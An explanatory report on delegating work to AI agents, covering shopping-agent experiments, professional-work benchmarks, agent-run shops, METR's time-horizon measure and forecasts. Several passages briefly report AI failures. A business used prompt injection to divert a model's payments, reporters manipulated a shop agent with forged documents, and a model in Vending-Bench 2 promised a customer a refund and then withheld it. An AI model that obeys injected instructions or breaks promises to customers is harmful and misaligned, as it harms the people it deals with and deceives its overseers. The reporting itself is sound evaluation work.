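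*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues, found that advertising by the shop had a different effect. They built an imitation online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored, but they favoured ones the shop endorsed and were strongly influenced by a product's position on the page. An agent may therefore shield its user from Amazon's advertising but still be influenced by its own maker's.

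In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November 2025, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 business agents, messaged them and paid. The researchers measured welfare, meaning how much the customers valued what they got, minus what they paid. With good search results, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare.

Customers did worse when their agents had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total for GPT-5's customers fell from about 2,000 to 1,400, and for Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600. The agents generally took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. If real agents behave like this, shops will compete to answer first. Some models were also easy to cheat. A dishonest business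 could use prompt injection to get GPT-4o to send it all the payments, while Sonnet 4 resisted. All these models are now old, and their successors resist injection much better, but that doesn't mean they compare more offers.

Anthropic tried the same idea with real belongings in Project Deal (2026). Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In some runs, Anthropic gave part of the group a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, without telling them. They got worse prices than the people represented by Opus 4.5 and didn't notice.

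## How much of a paid job can be handed to an agent?

An errand usually ends in something the user can check quickly, such as a restaurant reservation or a calendar entry. A job is harder to define and check. For example, a deputy might have a month to explain why sales are falling in Spain. The deputy first has to find out what the director wants, which may be a plan that keeps the Madrid office open. The local distributor will answer some questions and avoid others. A customer's remark in the first week may not make sense until the fourth. The deputy is also accountable if the plan fails.

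An agent can't take responsibility for the work, so its user has to understand it well enough to defend it. Weeks of dealing with other people are also hard to reproduce in a test. Most researchers therefore give agents one well-defined piece of a job and ask people who know the trade whether the result is good enough.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The agent gets the brief and the input files and has to produce the finished work. One client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Another wants a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and had a price of $200.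 The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very long.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the failures were amateurish and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Some were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some had several faults.

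Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 produced passing work on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, had also given the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents had only an hour in the first tests. Some of the sixfold rise must come from these changes to the setup. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

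If a client sent Fable 5 six projects, about one would come back fit to use, and the client might need some skill to tell which one. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

### Office tasks

Agents do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. An account manager might have to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list, or an investigator might have to combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

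Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. A second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries and most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's work. They rated about 29% of these entries as bad or catastrophic.

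By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was winning or tying 84.9% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reported scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis that compares models only with one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. By the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer Sol's work over GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the current version with 1,866 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. Models are still improving at this work, but the new ratings don't measure how often a professional would do it better.

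### Code that a maintainer would merge

Programming tests used to measure whether new code passed a project's automated checks. The people responsible for a project, its maintainers, also care whether the code is easy to read and fits with the rest of the project. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the checks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

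FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. For version 1.1, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions, and avoid unrelated tidying and unnecessary test files, which suggests where models lose marks. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set in September 2026, almost the same as Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The two versions are different tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that models got worse.

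### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on another

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appear to have similar standards for passing, since both test whether the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. They differ mainly in their tasks. GDPval's mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models produce easily. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are mostly visual, and agents are still bad at using 3D modeling and video software. A single flaw can also make a visual project unusable, as when a ring's prongs are too badly shaped to hold its stone, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be better than the professional's.

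The length of a task doesn't consistently predict whether an agent will succeed. On GDPval, models win most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks get longer. On the freelance projects, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time the freelancer took. An agent can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. This is a problem for time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can complete.

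The amount of help in the instructions matters too. GDPval's tasks state what the client wants and supply the files needed. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, surrounds the relevant files with duplicates and other clients' papers. Its tasks take an expert only about two hours, but in February 2026 the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models.

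In all three tests, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what "modern" means, show a rough version or learn from the last project. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with very high scores would change how people do their jobs without replacing the whole job. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

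A test closer to actual employment supports them. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Agents that ran a shop

In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses. Under the name Claudius, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

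Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced a plan to end the discounts, then began offering them again within days. A new shop manager might make any of these mistakes once, but Claudius kept making them because it didn't learn reliably from the results.

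In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in three cities and had few loss-making weeks. Better models helped, and so did stricter procedures, such as requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed another agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved customers' requests for generous terms about eight times as often as it refused them. Two agents built on similar models may share a weakness, so one is a poor supervisor for the other.

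Customers could still take advantage of Claudius. When The Wall Street Journal put a version in its newsroom that winter, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, partly by showing it forged documents from an imaginary board. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. The reporters were trying to break it, but some customers of a real business would also try to exploit it.

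Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending machine business, and each model starts with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record by finishing with about $8,000 on average. In at least one case, it saved money by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to send it. An owner who looked only at the final balance would have missed this. The same problem affects any work that people judge by its result, because the result may not show how the agent achieved it.

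### How long people leave agents alone

Programmers have delegated more to agents than almost anyone else. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how people used Claude Code, its coding agent. Half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, so a few users were already letting the agent do a substantial piece of work alone.

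New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

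A user has to know the work to supervise it like this. Programmers can run the code, see which lines changed and undo them, but someone who delegates a negotiation with a supplier can't undo an offer. Even in software, long unsupervised runs are still unusual. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people had steered or contributed to about 88% of its code changes.

### When delegation saves time

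Delegation pays only if explaining the task, checking the result and repairing it take less time than doing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of this. Their experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the expert starts again whenever the model's work isn't good enough, the expected time is:

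4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, but it would have saved them only 11% of their time. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would have added about an hour to each task. On these figures, a model is worth trying only if it succeeds at least about 28% of the time.

At GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9%, counting ties as successes and leaving the other figures unchanged, the expected time falls to about 174 minutes, nearly two-thirds of it spent on checking. Even a perfect model would save at most about 290 minutes if the expert still spent 109 minutes checking its work. Reviewers get faster with practice, so the real limit is probably higher.

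Skipping the review saves the most time but exposes the user to the worst mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, about one task in 55 would be catastrophic. Someone who delegated one task every working day would get such a result about every 11 weeks. Newer models lose less often, but one such mistake could outweigh everything the agent had saved that year.

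These estimates also leave out the time it takes to write the instructions. With that included, the expected saving is:

time saved = H − [S + R + (1 − w) × F]

H is the time the user would need to do the work alone, S is the time to specify it, R is the time to check the result, w is the chance that the result is acceptable, and F is the time to fix it if it isn't. Suppose H is ten hours for the report on Spanish sales.

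| Situation | Specify | Check | Chance it is acceptable | Fix if not | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author can repair a faulty draft | 1 hour | 2 hours | 60% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| The author has to discard a faulty draft | 1 hour | 2 hours | 60% | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| A weaker agent, and faulty drafts are useless | 1 hour | 2 hours | 20% | 10 hours | Loses 1 hour |
| The agent already knows the business | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 80% | 5 hours | 6¾ hours |

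An agent that remembers the company's products, its earlier reports and the director's preferences saves time because it needs less explanation and gets more right. But a five-minute e-mail isn't worth delegating if it takes three minutes to explain and two to check, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

People are bad at judging these savings by feel. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated that the returning programmers saved 18% of their time, though the margin of error included no saving. The result is also hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without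 AI.

Agents can take over some of the checking. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 open-ended tasks from work, study and everyday life, such as researching a subject and preparing slides. Having the agent compare its finished work with the original request and repair what was missing raised its average score from 0.771 to 0.804 and added two minutes to a run of about 28 minutes. The number of tasks that scored zero fell from nine to two, while the number with perfect scores hardly changed, so the check mainly prevented complete failures. Also dividing each task into parts raised the average score to 0.821, but the average run took 54 minutes.

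The user still can't leave the final judgment to a model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A client would therefore have had good reason to refuse at least about two-thirds of the projects the judge approved.

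## How fast is the range of work that can be delegated growing?

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person about two seconds, such as picking out the script among several files. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take an expert about a working week. Both figures are time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. They suggest that people will soon be able to delegate much longer jobs, but they mostly describe software work, and the models fail half the time on tasks of these lengths.

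### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score nearly all of them. One of the longer tasks, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip.

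Each model then attempts every task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. METR fits h and b to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

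*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, both of which a butler also needs.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second version) | November 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
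| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8½ to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, but some accounts still give its earlier estimate of 14½ hours for Opus 4.6.

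The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which makes it 3.6 times as long each year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, growing about sevenfold a year, and since 2024 every 89 days, growing about 17-fold a year. Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the results barely show where its success rate would drop to half, so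 the interval around that estimate becomes very wide. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) therefore used only five difficult tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons with much longer and more open-ended tasks. It puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. Faisal gives the doubling time for the updated horizons as roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year.

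The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, and including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects an error that makes the horizons too long, because its contractors are new to each project and probably take longer than someone who already knows it.

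The pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, links the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Developers could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

### What a 16-hour horizon means for an errand

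A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to turn a horizon into a success rate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls by half with each additional h of length, as a radioactive sample does with each half-life:

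P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

If h is 16 hours, the agent succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 5 hours, and at least 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. It reaches 99.9% only on tasks of less than a minute and a half. A model that can do two days of programming half the time might therefore be reliable enough to act as a butler only on very small jobs.

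METR's measurements are even less encouraging, because they fall below what the half-life rule predicts. For Opus 4.6, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes, but METR's figure is 1 hour 10 minutes. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, where the rule would predict 44 minutes.

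Opus 4.6's two horizons imply that b is about 0.6. The table compares the success rates that follow from each formula.

| Time a person needs | Half-life rule | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

The half-life rule overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. There will be even very short tasks that a model can't do at all.

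Neither formula gives a reliable figure for 99% success. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because faulty tasks would distort the result. If one task in fifty has a scoring error that fails correct answers, even a perfect agent can't score 99%. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, while the half-life rule gives ten minutes. For a butler to succeed at 99% of two-hour tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon would have to double about three and a half times under the half-life rule, but about eight and a half times if METR's curve kept its shape.

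Success rates of 80% to 95% are better supported. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 would fail about 13% of tasks that take a person half an hour. A busy user might delegate twenty such tasks a week, and two or three of them would fail. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape would fail about 7%, or one or two a week. The length of the tasks that models can do has grown much faster than their failure rate on ordinary tasks has fallen.

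### Do results on software carry over to errands?

An agent that orders groceries or rearranges a trip usually has to read web pages and click, while METR's tasks mostly involve writing code and typing commands. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the two kinds of work, along with mathematics, science questions, video and self-driving. Its figures are rougher than those for software because it estimated horizons from published benchmark scores. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. Horizons for self-driving grew more slowly.

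If computer use and software grew at the same rate, computer use would stay a fixed number of years behind. For example, with a 64-fold gap and a doubling time of four months, computer use would take six doublings, or two years, to reach software's current level, and software would have grown another 64-fold by then.

Newer results suggest the gap is still large. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best full success rate on them is 41.7%. So the 50% horizon for that kind of work is probably no more than about an hour and a half, compared with a working week for software. This comparison is rough because the two tests score work differently and the figures come from different models. But the shorter figure is a better starting point for a user planning what to delegate.

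METR's tasks are also tidier than most people's work. The instructions contain everything the agent needs, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people, and a program can check whether it has succeeded. METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the chart often imply this. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would be closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours than to a day's work by an experienced employee, and that most jobs have results that software can't score.

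Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their tasks for messiness, for example whether a mistake was irreversible or the situation changed during the task. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the tidier ones. This result is METR's best reply to its critics, because a chart that overstates what agents can do today may still show how fast they are improving. But even the messier tasks in that study were tidy enough for a program to score.

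OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examined real tasks that OpenAI employees gave to agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on this work than on METR's original tasks.

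Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these results and similar data from Google that METR-style charts are badly misleading. Naam extends the trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models shrinks the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

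These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is projected from index scores, not measured. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon a lot, since an agent can't complete 80% of the tasks of a given length if more than a fifth of them are impossible.

OpenAI's data still fits METR's curve well in one respect. If 46% success at around three hours and 80% at 12 minutes describe the same work, b is again about 0.6, and the 50% horizon is about two hours. Success on real work would then fall with length much as it does in METR's tests, but it would be far lower for tasks of the same length. A butler's errands are more like the employees' requests than METR's tests, because they too depend on context that the user hasn't written down.

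METR's November update includes work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The rating is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view unless an evaluation can pass METR's bar without being useful, but models do seem to be getting better at this work too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

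Models may improve unevenly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly tell success from failure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Many errands can be checked too. A developer can build an imitation airline site, let a model practise on it millions of times, and reward it whenever the database shows the right seat at the right price. It is much harder to write a program that scores whether a birthday plan would please someone's sister, or whether 11 p.m. was a good time to interrupt. Models should therefore improve faster at carrying out errands than at anticipating what a user needs or doing open-ended work.

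### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps companies build better models, the doubling time could get even shorter. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

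The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase in the rate at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

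The faster rate could be due to AI or to Anthropic buying more computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

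Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

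In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work. The share of code changes that still needed a person's help, 88%, is by itself weak evidence about speed, because it counts an engineer who corrects an agent with one sentence the same as one who spends the afternoon on the change, although the first saves far more time.

Both companies' results could be accurate. Anthropic may use agents more effectively, or the benefit may depend on which parts of a researcher's job agents can do. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as productive. If coding takes a fifth of the time, the same agents make the researcher only about 1.2 times as productive, which would be hard to detect in a company's overall progress.

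OpenAI's account is somewhere between the two. In September, in an earlier post also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Someone also has to define the tasks, and most users of a personal agent have less practice at defining tasks than OpenAI's researchers do.

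## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called software "still pretty dumb" and predicted that this would change completely within five years, Fortune (2023) reported. He expected that anyone online would be able to have an AI assistant that understood their life and made suggestions without being asked. "You won't have to use different apps for different tasks," he wrote in a blog post quoted in The Decoder's *Bill Gates says AI agents will send a shock wave*.

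His deadline, November 2028, is nearly two years away. For Gates to be right, most people who are online would have to be able to afford such an assistant and use it for routine jobs in place of separate apps. The products he predicted have largely arrived. Muse is free for most uses, and Dots come with a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription, though neither is available everywhere. There is much less sign so far of the change in habits he predicted. Bain estimates that agents make only 0.4% of the world's online purchases.

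### Three predictions from 2025

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes, a few months at a time, how AI might develop until it far surpasses people. In the scenario, companies would advertise agents as personal assistants by mid-2025. A user could type "order me a burrito on DoorDash", and the agent would ask for confirmation before buying anything. But these assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage".

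In February 2026, two of the group graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and decided that the passage "seems correct". They cited ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and which few people adopted. Their verdict is fair, but half of the prediction was easy because OpenAI's Operator, on sale since January 2025, already ordered food and asked before paying. The prediction that few people would use such assistants was riskier, and it held until Muse gained 10 million users in the autumn of 2026.

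Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported where they had been wrong. They had predicted 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organisation they work for, raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Sam Altman had made a bolder forecast on 6 January 2025, when he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025) and "materially change the output of companies" (Newport, *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would soon do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

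Altman's "may" makes the forecast hard to refute, since one agent at one company could count as joining the workforce. A fairer test is whether agents noticeably increased companies' output in 2025. They probably did in programming. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Sales are only indirect evidence of output, but companies rarely pay that much for something that doesn't help. Agents contributed little to most other work. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Altman was probably right about programming but at least a year early about nearly all other work, since no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee even in November 2026.

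In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to predictions like Altman's by saying on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this would be "the decade of agents". He meant agents that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. He thought existing agents lacked intelligence, were poor at using a computer and couldn't remember what they were told, and that fixing these problems would take about ten years.

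Karpathy's forecast implies that such agents won't arrive until around 2035, so it is too early to judge his date. Progress on the obstacles he listed has been uneven. Models now beat the human baseline on OSWorld's computer tasks, but memory has improved less, because agents rarely ask the questions that would make their notes about a user useful. An agent that worked like a good employee in 2028 would prove Karpathy's forecast wrong, and several of the forecasters below think that quite likely.

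### Where forecasters were too slow, and where too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers should have expected whatever they promised within six months to take between six and 18. If Altman's one-year forecast also takes one to three times as long as he said, it will come true between January 2026 and January 2028.

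Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven for which a foundation offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054. In late 2025, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

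Todd's comparison relies heavily on company revenue and on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Forecasts about messier work have erred in the other direction. Early in 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best agent would pass more than 20% of the freelance projects by the end of the year, and about even odds of more than 30%. The best result from the Center for AI Safety's tests is 15.8%. A newer model could still raise it before the market closes, and only about 20 people had traded, using play money. Even so, this miss deserves at least as much weight as the ones in mathematics when estimating how soon an agent could take over a varied job.

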